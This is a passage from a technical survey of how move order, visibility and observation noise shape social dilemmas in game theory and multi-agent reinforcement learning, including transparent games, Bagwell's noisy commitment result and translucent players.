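### Priority and information

Processing one player's action first is different from leaking information, which would let the later player see that action and respond to it. In the Cleanup example, both players choose their actions from observations that the program took before either beam fired. The player who fires second therefore learns nothing about the other's action before choosing, and its view is out of date when its beam fires.

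Priority and extra information can occur separately. If an auctioneer opens sealed bids in alphabetical order and the first of two equal bids wins, Ann has priority over Ben, but neither has seen the other's bid. If two players lay their cards face up, one after the other, and the scoring ignores the order, the later player has more information but neither has priority.

A researcher can test for priority by holding the players' actions fixed and swapping their order. If the outcome changes, the order confers priority. To test for a leak, the researcher can change the first player's action and check whether the second player's choice changes within the same step.

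When the program always lets Ann into the shoal, Ben stays away because he expects her to go. If she unexpectedly stays away too, he earns 3, but he would have taken the shoal and earned 4 if he had seen her choice first.

### What the remedies do to the game

Programmers can randomise the processing order, which removes any lasting advantage but still gives one player priority in each clash. Randomising can also change the type of dilemma, as the coin toss does at the shoal.

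Random order can also make cooperation harder to learn. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of players who each had a door to unlock but had to share one key. Each player earned a small reward for opening their own door, and both got a larger one if both doors opened. To get the larger reward, the first player to use the key had to drop it for the other. Compared with runs where the same player always acted first, success fell sharply when the players took turns acting first from one episode to the next. It almost disappeared when the program chose the first player at random.

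Malenfant and Richards suggest that the players could no longer predict who would reach the key first. Neither player gained by withholding the key, so the failure came from difficulty in learning rather than from temptation to withhold it. The result comes from one task and one type of learner, but it suggests that a fixed order can help players settle into complementary roles.

Another remedy is to delay the observations. If everyone acts on a view from several steps ago, nobody can see an action from the current step, whatever the processing order. But a delay does not determine who gets a contested square, and it leaves players less time to respond. If overfishing takes 200 steps, an extra delay of 20 steps reduces Ann's opportunities to respond from 199 to 179. In the two-step game, where each player can switch after seeing the other's preparations, an extra delay of one step would make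 retaliation impossible.

Terry and colleagues favour explicit turns, in which each player acts on a fresh observation that includes the effects of the previous player's action. This prevents the Cleanup bug, because the second player sees the current state of the river before firing its beam. In a social dilemma, though, fresh observations can leak information about the previous player's action, so a programmer who switches to explicit turns to fix a bug may turn a simultaneous dilemma into a sequential one.

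Explicit turns also require someone to choose the order. *PMAT* (2025) shows that the order in which team members choose their actions can change their joint action, and it presents a method for finding a good order. *AOAD-MAT* (2025) trains a network to predict which member should decide next. A team can judge an order by the reward its members share, but players with conflicting interests have no common standard. In Chicken, for example, each player would prefer to go first.

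To keep the game simultaneous, a programmer can store each player's action without showing it to the others, as in the equivalence proof, and then work out the effects of all the actions together from the state at the start of the step. In Cleanup, both beams would then stop at the nearer tile, regardless of how the players are numbered. The programmer still needs a fair rule for every possible clash between actions, and Terry and colleagues warn that it is easy to miss a clash even in a simple game.

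### Actions that end at different times

Even when the program treats everyone fairly within a step, the players may not all be ready to choose at the same time. A fisher who returns early can plan another trip while the other is still at sea. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, represent such choices as macro-actions, which can last many steps. Their model is a partially observable Markov game in which all players share one reward. A macro-action consists of:

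- an initiation set, which specifies when a player may start it;
- a policy for choosing the basic action at each step;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping, based on what the player has done and seen.

In one example, pushing a large box in a warehouse takes two robots. Macro-actions end at different times, so a robot has to estimate its partners' progress from its knowledge of how their macro-actions work.

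The termination condition also determines how soon a player can respond to another. If Ann's macro-action is "fish until the hold is full", which takes 150 steps, and she sees Ben start to overfish at step 10, she will keep fishing for another 140 steps. If it is "fish until the hold is full or Ben starts to overfish", she can respond immediately. In *Learning Multi-Robot Decentralized Macro-Action-Based Policies via a Centralized Q-Net* (2019), robots receive basic observations at every step, but the separate observation they use to choose their next macro-action updates only when the current one ends.

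A modeller also has to decide what happens to the other players when one finishes an action. *Option-Critic in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2019) ends the team's joint action as soon as any member's part ends. In *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) and *ToMacVF* (2025), only players who have finished choose again. The others remain committed to their actions, so a player who has just finished may be able to see what they are doing and respond while they continue.

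*Cooperative UAVs for Remote Data Collection under Limited Communications* (2026) uses a queue to order drones' decisions by when their current actions end. The drone that finishes first receives a new observation, chooses its next action and rejoins the queue. Suppose Ann's current action ends at minute 3 and Ben's at minute 5. Ann chooses first, and if her new action lasts four minutes, Ben chooses next. The queue works like a next-agent function in which action durations determine the order, though two actions that end at the same time still need a tie-break.

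Most research on macro-actions concerns teams with a shared reward, in which no member can gain at the team's expense. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (2021) defines a version with separate rewards, which a social dilemma would need. It notes that rewards are easier to define for cooperative teams, because it may not matter which member completes a task.

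### When the clock does not wait

Timing may matter less in a large population. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Yang, 2026) lets anywhere from one player to all of them act in each step. Each player responds to how the whole population is distributed across situations, rather than to particular individuals. Yang proves that, under certain assumptions, there is exactly one equilibrium however many players act per step. In two simulated games, one about choosing resources and one about joining queues, a learning method performed almost equally well whether one player or everyone acted in each step.

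The proof assumes that a situation becomes less attractive as more players join it. This may be true of traffic or fishing grounds, but in a Stag Hunt, hunting becomes more attractive as others join. The result is also an approximation whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of players, so it offers little guidance about two fishers.

Other recent environments keep running while players decide. In *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, the simulated clock advances while a model generates its response. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a shooting game for up to four players, which advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds. At each step, the game carries out a player's action if one is ready, and otherwise the player does nothing. How often a player acts therefore depends on how quickly it decides.

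Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro typically took 3.2 seconds to respond, or about 81 game steps at the faster setting. In a cooperative task, it scored 0.78 when the game waited for its response and 0.04 at the faster setting. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the difficulty of coordinating in real time. But the model's score also fell, from 0.93 to 0.16, when it played a similar task alone, so slow responses would have caused much of the drop even without teammates.

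In a four-player contest, the much faster Qwen 3.5 9B improved slightly, from 0.09 to 0.12. In a companion experiment, a program that acted at random improved by the same amount. This supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the small model gained because its stronger opponents got worse, rather than because it made better decisions in real time.

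## Does seeing the other player's move first change a one-off dilemma?

A programmer can decide who sees whose action, but between people or animals it depends on who happens to choose first, and neither may know that in advance. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues, 2020) models this situation as a "transparent game". In each round, either player 1 sees player 2's choice before making its own, player 2 sees player 1's choice before making its own, or neither sees the other's. A player's p_see is the probability that it sees its partner's choice before choosing.

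They illustrate the idea with the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the suspects write their statements and seal them in envelopes, the game is simultaneous. If the police question them in one room, one after the other, it is sequential. If they sit in one room and may answer whenever they like, each will sometimes hear the other's answer before answering, and the game is transparent.

### How reaction times set p_see

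Suppose Ann and Ben each decide at a random moment between four and five in the morning, and each needs 15 minutes to make out what the other has decided. Ann sees Ben's choice in time if she decides more than 15 minutes after he does, which happens on 28% of mornings. Ben sees hers equally often, and on the remaining 44% neither sees the other's choice in time. Each player's chance of seeing the other's choice, p_see, would fall to 12.5% if they needed half an hour and rise to 50% if they needed no time. Unakafov and colleagues make the same kind of calculation with a more realistic distribution of reaction times, a bell curve with a long tail of slow responses.

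At most one of two players can see the other's choice before making its own, so the two players' probabilities of doing so (p_see) add up to at most 1. Equally fast players have the same p_see, which therefore cannot exceed one half. A slower player can have a p_see above one half, but only if its partner's is below one half.

The familiar games are special cases. If p_see is 0 for both players, they move simultaneously. If it is 0 for one and 1 for the other, they move in a fixed order. If it is 0.5 for both, they move one after the other in random order.

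A plan for a one-off transparent game covers what to do after seeing nothing, after seeing the partner cooperate and after seeing the partner defect. A player who has seen nothing does not know whether the partner is about to see its choice. Choices are final, so only a player who has not yet chosen can respond to the other's choice. In the two-step game of headings and nets, by contrast, a fisher could still turn back after seeing the other's preparations.

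### The Prisoner's Dilemma: a seen cooperator is a target

With the payoffs used so far (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), defection is dominant, so Ben defects whatever he sees Ann choose. Ann can't see Ben's choice, but she knows that he will defect if he sees hers, and that otherwise they are playing the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so she defects too.

Unakafov and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the one-off game ends in mutual defection, whatever p_see is. They do find some harmless variety among the equilibria. A player can promise to cooperate with probability x after seeing the partner cooperate, and the promise costs nothing because nobody ever cooperates. It has to stay small enough not to tempt the partner, though. Writing p for p_see, the limit is

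x ≤ ((1 − p)/p) × (P − S)/(R − S).

When p is 0.5, x can be at most one third. If Ben promised more, Ann would do better to cooperate, and Ben would then do better to break his promise. Subgame perfection rules out all such promises because they are not credible.

A more promising plan is to cooperate unless the partner has visibly defected. Two players who both follow it earn 3 each. If one switches to constant defection, it earns 1 when the partner sees it and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3p, so it gains nothing by switching once p reaches one third. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the same as in the two-step game with fog. But a player can still gain by cooperating when it chooses blind and defecting when it sees the partner cooperate. This earns 3 + p on average, and the partner cannot retaliate because its choice is already final. The switching cost ruled out such last-moment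 defection in the two-step game, but there is no switching cost here.

One exception arises when cooperating takes longer than defecting and a player preparing to cooperate can still change its mind. Unakafov and colleagues call these assumptions artificial. Under them, cooperators often see a defector's choice in time to avoid being exploited. With T raised to 5, a population of such cooperators can resist defectors if each sees a defector's choice with a probability above 5/8, though a population of defectors can also resist cooperators. The cooperators would lose this protection if a defector learned to wait as long as they do, because it could meet cooperators who had not seen its choice and earn more than they earn from each other.

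### The Stag Hunt: being seen is an invitation

In the Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), a player who sees the partner's choice does best by copying it. A player who cooperates without seeing the partner's choice can therefore gain from being seen, because the partner will then want to cooperate too.

Suppose that both players expect each other to defect when choosing blind. Ann considers going for the stag anyway. With probability p Ben sees her and joins in, which gives her R. With probability 1 − 2p neither sees the other, Ben defects, and she gets S. If she defects instead, she gets P in both cases. Going for the stag is better when

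pR + (1 − 2p)S > (1 − p)P, that is, when p > (P − S)/(R + P − 2S).

For these payoffs, the threshold is 1/5. If p_see is 0.1, hunting the stag contributes 0.4 to Ann's average payoff and defecting contributes 0.9, so she defects. If p_see is 0.25, hunting the stag contributes 1 and defecting contributes 0.75, so she hunts the stag, even though she expects Ben to defect whenever he has not seen her move. Ben reasons the same way, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when p_see is above 1/5.

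That conclusion assumes that the players' plans are credible. If both players threatened to defect whatever they saw, mutual defection would be a Nash equilibrium at any p_see. But the threat is not credible, because a player who saw its partner leave for the stag would do worse by carrying it out. The results for Chicken depend on the same assumption.

Visibility also helps below the threshold. In the simultaneous game, Ann should hunt only if she thinks Ben is at least 50% likely to hunt. When p_see is 0.1, it is enough that he is 31% likely to hunt when choosing blind.

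### Chicken: being seen is a threat

A player who sees its partner's choice in Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) should do the opposite: defect on a cooperator, and give way to a defector. If Ann defects blind and Ben sees her, he gives way and she gets 4. Suppose again that each expects the other to defect when choosing blind. By defecting, Ann gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − 2p. By cooperating, she gets S in both cases. Defecting is better when

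pT + (1 − 2p)P > (1 − p)S, that is, when p > (S − P)/(T + S − 2P).

The threshold is again 1/5. Above it, each player defects whenever it has not seen the other's move, and gives way only after seeing the other defect. Below it, the equilibria resemble those of the simultaneous game. In two, one player gives way and the other does not, and in another both randomise.

The next table shows how visibility affects both games. For Chicken, it uses the equilibrium in which both players have the same plan.

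| p_see | Stag Hunt: chance of partner hunting blind that makes hunting worthwhile | Chicken: chance of defecting when blind | Chicken: average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 69% | 1.59 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 2.50 |

In Chicken, a small chance of seeing the other player's move lowers payoffs. Both players give way less often because the other might see their move and yield, but when p_see is low the other seldom sees it, so they collide more often. Payoffs return to their original level only at a p_see of 0.4. Even at 0.5, where the players never collide, they average 2.5, less than the 3 each would earn if both cooperated.

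Unakafov and colleagues focus on Bach-or-Stravinsky, a milder relative of Chicken. Two people prefer different concerts but would rather go together than alone. Each either insists on the preferred concert or accommodates the other. A player who insists gets 4 if the other accommodates and 2 if both insist; a player who accommodates gets 3 if the other insists and 1 if both accommodate. This is not a social dilemma in the sense used here, since mutual accommodation is the worst result for both, but the equilibria have the same structure as in Chicken. Above a visibility threshold of 1/3, the only equilibrium is for each player to insist unless they have seen the other insist. Greater visibility helps here because the players end up at separate concerts less often.

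In games of this kind, the faster player has an advantage. Suppose Ann decides faster than Ben in Chicken, so he sees her choice with probability 0.4 and she sees his with probability 0.05. If Ben plans to defect whenever he can't see Ann's choice, her blind choices earn her an average of 1.6 if she defects and 0.95 if she gives way. If Ann plans to defect whenever she can't see Ben's choice, his blind choices earn him an average of 0.2 if he defects and 0.6 if he gives way. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which Ann defects and Ben gives way when they choose blind.

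This gives players in Chicken a reason to hurry. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, players usually have a reason to wait, because a defector wants to choose too late for the partner to respond and a cooperator wants to check for defection first. Unakafov and colleagues conclude that evolution would favour the shortest permitted reaction time in Bach-or-Stravinsky and the longest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They therefore gave all players the same average speed in their simulations of repeated play.

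### Why fear disappears and greed stays

In the Stag Hunt, the only reason to defect is fear of cooperating alone. When choices are final, a moderate chance that the partner will see a player's move before choosing removes that fear, because a partner who sees cooperation does better by cooperating too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, greed remains a reason to defect, because a player who sees the other cooperate gains by defecting.

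The two-step game seems to contradict this, since visibility there reduced greed much more than fear. The games differ in how players can respond to what they see. In the two-step game, a cooperator who saw early defection could retaliate before the defector had finished, and the cost of turning back discouraged both players from defecting late. In the transparent game, a defector who chooses second faces neither retaliation nor that cost. Visibility can restrain greed only if the other player sees the defection in time to respond.

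### When the view is blurred

In a transparent game, a player either sees the other's choice correctly or knows that it has seen nothing. A fisher peering through haze, by contrast, always sees something but can never be sure that it is right, and this difference matters a great deal in theory.

The economist Kyle Bagwell showed why with an example about market leaders. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg pointed out that a firm can gain by committing to a large output before a competitor chooses, because the competitor will then produce less. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether this advantage comes from moving first or from being seen to move first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example, with the leader's first in each cell. The output labels are simplified here.

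| | Follower: low output | Follower: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: high output | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: normal output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, normal output is dominant for the leader, so the follower also chooses normal output and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice clearly, it chooses low output when the leader chooses high, which gives it 2 instead of 1, and normal output when the leader chooses normal, which gives it 4 instead of 3. The leader therefore chooses high output and gets 5 instead of 4.

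Now let the follower receive a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the leader always chose high output. Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, spells out what follows:

1. In equilibrium, the follower knows the leader's plan and is certain that output is high.
2. If a report of normal output arrives, the follower concludes that the report is wrong, since errors do happen and the leader always chooses high output.
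3. The follower therefore chooses low output whatever the report says.
4. The leader can now switch to normal output without provoking any response, and get 6 instead of 5.

The supposed equilibrium therefore fails. The only equilibrium without randomising is the simultaneous outcome, in which the leader chooses normal output and the follower would dismiss a report of high output as an error. This holds even if only one report in 10,000 is wrong. Bagwell shows more generally that the equilibria without randomising are exactly those of the simultaneous game, as long as the follower always has a single best reply.

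Letting the follower see the leader's move only some of the time, but accurately, does not have this drastic effect. *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) studies a similar market in which the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. The leader does not know which has happened. In the paper's example, each firm gets 6 in the simultaneous outcome, while successful leadership gives the leader 7 and the follower 2. If p is at least 3/4, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses high output for certain. If p is 2/3 or less, the leader chooses normal output. Between these values, every equilibrium involves randomising.

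So the leader can keep its advantage if the follower sees nothing a quarter of the time and sees clearly otherwise, but not, at least without randomising, if the follower always gets a report that is 99% accurate. This is because a follower who has clearly seen normal output cannot dismiss it as an error, whatever it expected to see.

The example also shows that being able to see the leader's choice can hurt the follower. The follower gets 6 when everyone knows that it cannot see the choice and 2 when everyone knows that it can. It gets less because the leader knows that it can see. The same is true in Chicken, where a player known to be watching has to give way.

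### Ways of restoring the advantage

Bagwell's argument depends on the follower being certain of the leader's plan. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, see no good reason to exclude equilibria in which players randomise. They show that when observation errors are rare, the game always has such an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome.

In the example with 1% errors, the leader chooses high output 99% of the time and normal output 1% of the time. A report of normal output is then equally likely to be true (0.01 × 0.99) or false (0.99 × 0.01). After this report, the follower expects 2.5 from either response, so it is willing to randomise and chooses low output about 49% of the time. After a report of high output, it always chooses low output. These responses make the leader indifferent between its two choices, and it averages about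 4.99, almost as much as with perfect visibility. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as reports are right at least three quarters of the time. In a third equilibrium, the leader hardly ever chooses high output.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection predicts the one that favours the leader. In *Loss of Commitment?*, Schlag and Oechsler examine various processes of evolution and learning and find that only one always leads to the leader's preferred outcome. The others can, and typically do, lead to the simultaneous-move outcome.

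Other replies relax the assumption that the follower is certain of what the leader will do. Kim proposes that players may abandon their expectations after a report that would be very unlikely if those expectations were right. A follower who expects high output may then believe a surprising report of normal output. With Bagwell's payoffs, if the follower believes every report and a share e of reports are wrong, the leader gets 5 − 2e on average from high output and 4 + 2e from normal output. High output is therefore better for the leader as long as fewer than a quarter of reports are wrong. But Kim's rule also allows the outcome of simultaneous play, and it helps the leader only if errors are rarer than the rule's cut-off for "very unlikely".

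Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that a follower ignores reports only if it has no doubt about what the leader will do, and that real followers nearly always have some doubt because they do not fully know the leader's preferences, beliefs or good sense. According to Kim, the advantage reappears in Maggi's *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* when the leader's choice depends on private information that does not directly affect the follower's payoff. The follower can then learn something from the report.

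With several leaders and followers, noise in observing the leaders' moves can still eliminate some outcomes of the noiseless game. But *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that, for almost all payoffs, equilibria of games with small errors come arbitrarily close to at least one of those outcomes.

### An experiment with envelopes

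Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the prediction on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as Bagwell's, with payoffs in German marks. If the leader chose high output and the follower chose low, the leader earned 4.80 and the follower 2.40. If both chose normal output, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. No combination of choices gave equal payoffs, which reduced the role of fairness.

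Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Followers read the outside, chose, and only then opened the envelope. In one group 1% of the chips produced a false report, and in another 10% did. A third group played without envelopes or errors. Each group had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same person twice. Another 22 students played ten rounds with a 10% chance of a false report.

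| Error rate | Rounds | Leaders choosing high output: first round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

Bagwell's prediction fits only the first round with 10% errors, when most leaders chose normal output. As the students gained experience, leaders moved towards high output in every group with errors. The group without errors did not improve, which Huck and Müller attribute mainly to boredom with such a simple game. This makes that group an imperfect baseline but does not explain why the others moved away from the prediction. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four variants of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

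Leaders learned to commit because followers believed the reports. After a report of high output, followers chose normal output in only 16 of about 210 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would always choose it.

It is less clear whether the students were playing van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the final rounds were compatible with it, but the followers' choices fitted less well. The equilibrium requires followers always to answer a report of high output with low output, and Huck and Müller could reject the hypothesis that they did so unless they allowed for occasional slips. They had few cases showing how followers responded to reports of normal output. Across all the rounds with errors, their tables show that followers answered such reports with low output in 14 of 102 cases. In the equilibrium, followers would do this about 49% of the time with a 1%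 error rate and 38% with a 10% error rate. The results better fit a simpler explanation, that most followers treated the report as true and leaders learned that they did.

### When looking costs something

A follower may also have to pay for a perfect view of the leader's move, as when Ben must burn fuel to sail close enough to inspect Ann's nets. If Ben is already certain what Ann will do, he gains nothing by looking, so he saves the fuel. Ann knows he will not look, so her choice cannot influence his, and they are back in the simultaneous game. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit this argument to Felix Várdy, who showed in 2004 that a cost of any size removes the leader's advantage from every equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

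In *The Fragility of Commitment*, John Morgan and Várdy extended the result to many standard games. They also found that the leader's advantage returns if players are less than fully rational, for example if they are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. Because the leader sometimes errs, the follower has a reason to watch, which in turn gives the leader a reason to commit.

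Whether a small observation cost removes the leader's advantage depends on what the follower pays to see. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy compare two kinds of competition for a prize. In their contests, the follower can pay to see how hard the leader has tried, but not how effective the effort was, and any cost, however small, eliminates the leader's advantage. In their tournaments, the follower can pay to see how effective the effort was, but not the effort itself, and the advantage survives small costs. This fits the logic of the other results, since a follower can be certain how hard the leader will try and still want to know how effective that effort was.

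A follower may also be able to choose how closely to observe the leader's move. In Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower can buy a more or less precise report of that move, but perfect precision is prohibitively expensive. If the leader is the favourite to win, there is an equilibrium in which it randomises and does better than it would if the follower could observe its move perfectly for free. Equilibria in which the leader does not randomise are the same as those of the simultaneous contest.

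### Which dilemmas does blurring affect?

An imperfect view of the leader's move can destroy the leader's advantage only if the outcome the leader prefers is not already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In the Stag Hunt, the leader prefers mutual cooperation, which is an equilibrium. If Ben expects Ann to hunt the stag, he will dismiss a report that she is hunting hares, but she has no reason to exploit his trust because she gets 4 from hunting the stag with him and only 3 from hunting hares. In Chicken, the leader prefers to defect while the follower gives way, which is also an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving first gives no advantage even when the follower sees the move clearly.

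Making the view of the first move slightly unreliable does bring back equilibria that a perfect view removes. When Ben is sure to see Ann's choice in the Stag Hunt, she can cooperate and expect him to follow, so mutual defection is not credible. When his view is slightly unreliable, mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again, because Ben expects Ann to defect and takes any sign of cooperation for an error, so she defects. In theory, then, seeing the first move removes the fear of cooperating alone only if the second player can trust what he sees. The experiment with Berlin students suggests that people may trust a fairly reliable view anyway, though their game was about market leadership, not cooperation.

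Bagwell's result applies in full when only one of the players is greedy. Suppose Ann has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Ben those of the Stag Hunt. In the simultaneous game Ann defects, so Ben does too, and each gets 1. If Ben sees Ann's choice clearly, he copies it, so she cooperates and gets 3, while he gets 4. But if his view is slightly blurred and he is certain that she will cooperate, he will ignore any sign that she has not, so she can defect and get 4. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. If Ben believed what he saw, Ann would do better to cooperate as long as he was wrong less than a third of the time.

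## What if a player's intention shows before it acts?

In the examples so far, Ben responds to something Ann has already done, such as loading extra nets. But people also give away what they are about to do. Poker players have tells, and a company's plans can leak. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) calls players "translucent" if each believes that the others might notice a change in its plans and change their own in response. Standard game theory assumes that players are opaque, so that one player's change of plan has no effect on anyone else's.

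Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two large firms, each of which can sue the other. A firm gains a small amount r by suing and loses a much larger amount p if it is sued. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board first, and a decision to sue leaks with probability ε. If the other firm would respond to a leak by suing too, a firm that sues gains r but loses εp on average, so it does better not to sue whenever εp is greater than r. For example, if suing gains $1 million and being sued costs $20 million, a firm does better not to sue when the chance of a leak is above 5%.

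### How likely must detection be?

Suppose Ann plans to cooperate and is sure that Ben will too, unless he notices that she has switched to defection. Let α be the probability that he notices, in which case he defects as well. Ann gets R if she keeps to her plan. If she switches, she gets P with probability α and T otherwise. Cooperating is at least as good when

R ≥ αP + (1 − α)T, that is, α ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

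This has the same form as the visibility threshold in the two-step game. With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), α must be at least one third.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, drop the assumption that Ann is sure of Ben. She thinks that he will cooperate with probability β if he notices nothing. They also describe the dilemma in terms of costs and benefits: a cooperator pays c to give the other player b, which is larger than c. If Ann cooperates, she gets βb − c on average. If she switches, she saves c, but the chance that Ben cooperates falls from β to (1 − α)β, so she gets (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when

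αβb ≥ c.

The product αβ is the chance that switching would cost Ann a favour she would otherwise have received.

The standard payoffs correspond to b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. If Ann thinks Ben is 80% likely to cooperate, α must be at least 1/(3 × 0.8), or about 42%, for cooperation to be worthwhile. At an α of 50%, she gets 2.4 on average by cooperating and 2.2 by switching. If she thinks he is less than one third likely to cooperate, even certain detection would not make cooperation worthwhile, because he will probably defect anyway.

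Two players' chances of seeing each other's choice in time (p_see) can't add up to more than 1, but α has no such limit, because both players can believe that their intentions are completely visible.

### Larger groups, lost luggage and price wars

In a public goods game, each of N players has a dollar to keep or to put in a shared pot, and each dollar in the pot pays every player ρ, which is less than 1. Contributing therefore costs a player 1 − ρ. If each of the others would independently notice a switch with probability α and stop contributing, a player who switches loses αβ(N − 1) contributions on average, each worth ρ. Contributing is at least as good when

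αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

The five fishers whose restraint was worth 0.5 to each of them were playing this kind of game. If each thinks the others are 80% likely to hold back, α has to be at least 31%. With eleven fishers, 12.5% is enough because more people might notice and respond. This assumes that each person is as observant in a large group as in a small one. If α were inversely proportional to the number of other players, group size would make no difference.

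In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage, and each submits a claim between a minimum and a maximum. If the claims match, the airline pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise it pays both the lower claim, but adds a bonus for the traveller who made it and deducts an equal penalty from the other. Each traveller wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum.

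Suppose claims can run from $2 to $100, and Ann is sure that Ben will claim $100 unless he notices her switching to a lower claim, in which case he will claim $2. The chance that he notices, α, is 10%. With a bonus of $10, claiming $99 would earn Ann $97.30 on average, so she does better claiming $100. With a bonus of $20, claiming $99 would earn her $105.30 on average, so she undercuts him. Capraro and Halpern's published condition would allow cooperation at the higher bonus too, apparently because of an algebraic slip, but they are right that a larger bonus makes cooperation harder.

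They also consider firms that compete on price, where the cheapest firm makes all the sales. Here cooperation is harder in a larger group, because a firm that charges the top price sells nothing unless every other firm charges it too. If each competitor is 80% likely to charge the top price and the lowest permitted price is half that price, charging the top price is never rational with five or more firms.

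### How well does this fit the experiments?

Capraro and Halpern list six patterns from earlier experiments. People cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller. They contribute more to public goods when the return is higher and when the group is larger. They cooperate less in the Traveler's Dilemma when the bonus is larger, and less in price competition when there are more firms or a higher minimum price. If people vary widely in their values of α and β, the conditions above imply all six patterns, but only the direction of each effect, and the patterns were known beforehand.

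A theory by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about the group's total payoff and about whoever is worst off, also implies all six. Capraro and Halpern's best evidence for translucency may come from an experiment by Shafir and Tversky. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, 63% of people defected when they did not know their partner's choice, and about 90% defected when they did. Concern for other people's payoffs can't easily explain this, because someone who would defect whatever their partner chose should also defect without knowing the choice. Translucency can explain it, because a change in Ann's intentions can't affect a choice that Ben has already made.

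*Translucent Players* (2018), the fuller version of the paper, suggests testing two predictions that had not been tested at the time. Cooperation should rise in the Traveler's Dilemma as the gap between the minimum and maximum claims widens, and in price competition as the top price rises.

### Why would anyone cooperate by default?

The argument allows cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma because it assumes that Ann starts out intending to cooperate, expects Ben to do the same, and expects him to defect if he notices her switch to defection. That last expectation is reasonable, since defection is Ben's dominant strategy. It is harder to explain why he would cooperate if he notices no switch. If he can tell that Ann intends to cooperate, he would gain by defecting. Only his belief that she would notice and respond stops him, so each player's cooperation depends on the other's.

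Translucency does not ensure that players start from cooperation. Halpern and Pass let players hold any beliefs about how others would respond to a switch. A rational player then rejects an option only if its highest possible payoff is below the lowest possible payoff of some other option. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating yields 0 or 3 and defecting yields 1 or 4, so a rational player might do either. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the players know each other's strategies, the theory does rule out one player cooperating while the other defects, because the cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting.

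Halpern and Pass considered adding the leaks to the game as explicit moves. They point out that it is then unclear what it means to "intend" an action, since a player might revise it after a leak, and that the chain of leaks and responses has no limit. Describing only the players' beliefs avoids these problems but leaves out who can change plans last. A player who chooses last can safely exploit a cooperator whose choice they can see, as in the transparent games of Unakafov and colleagues, unless switching carries a penalty, as in the two-step game. Ann's belief that Ben would catch her is correct only if she can never switch too late for him to respond.

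Capraro and Halpern's explanation requires only that people believe others might detect their intentions, whether or not this is true. In a typical experiment, strangers play anonymously through computers and have no way to detect each other's intentions. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their expectations from everyday life, where faces can reveal plans and people meet repeatedly. As evidence, they cite studies in which people cooperated more under time pressure, which suggests that cooperation is a default. They also cite studies in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and others in which pictures of watching eyes made people give more and litter less.

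This evidence is indirect. Pictures of eyes may make people think about their reputation rather than about a partner who could still respond, and Capraro and Halpern say that researchers have yet to measure α. But people could mistakenly believe for a long time that their intentions are visible, because someone who always cooperates never finds out whether a switch to defection would have gone unnoticed.

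### Paying for a look at the plan

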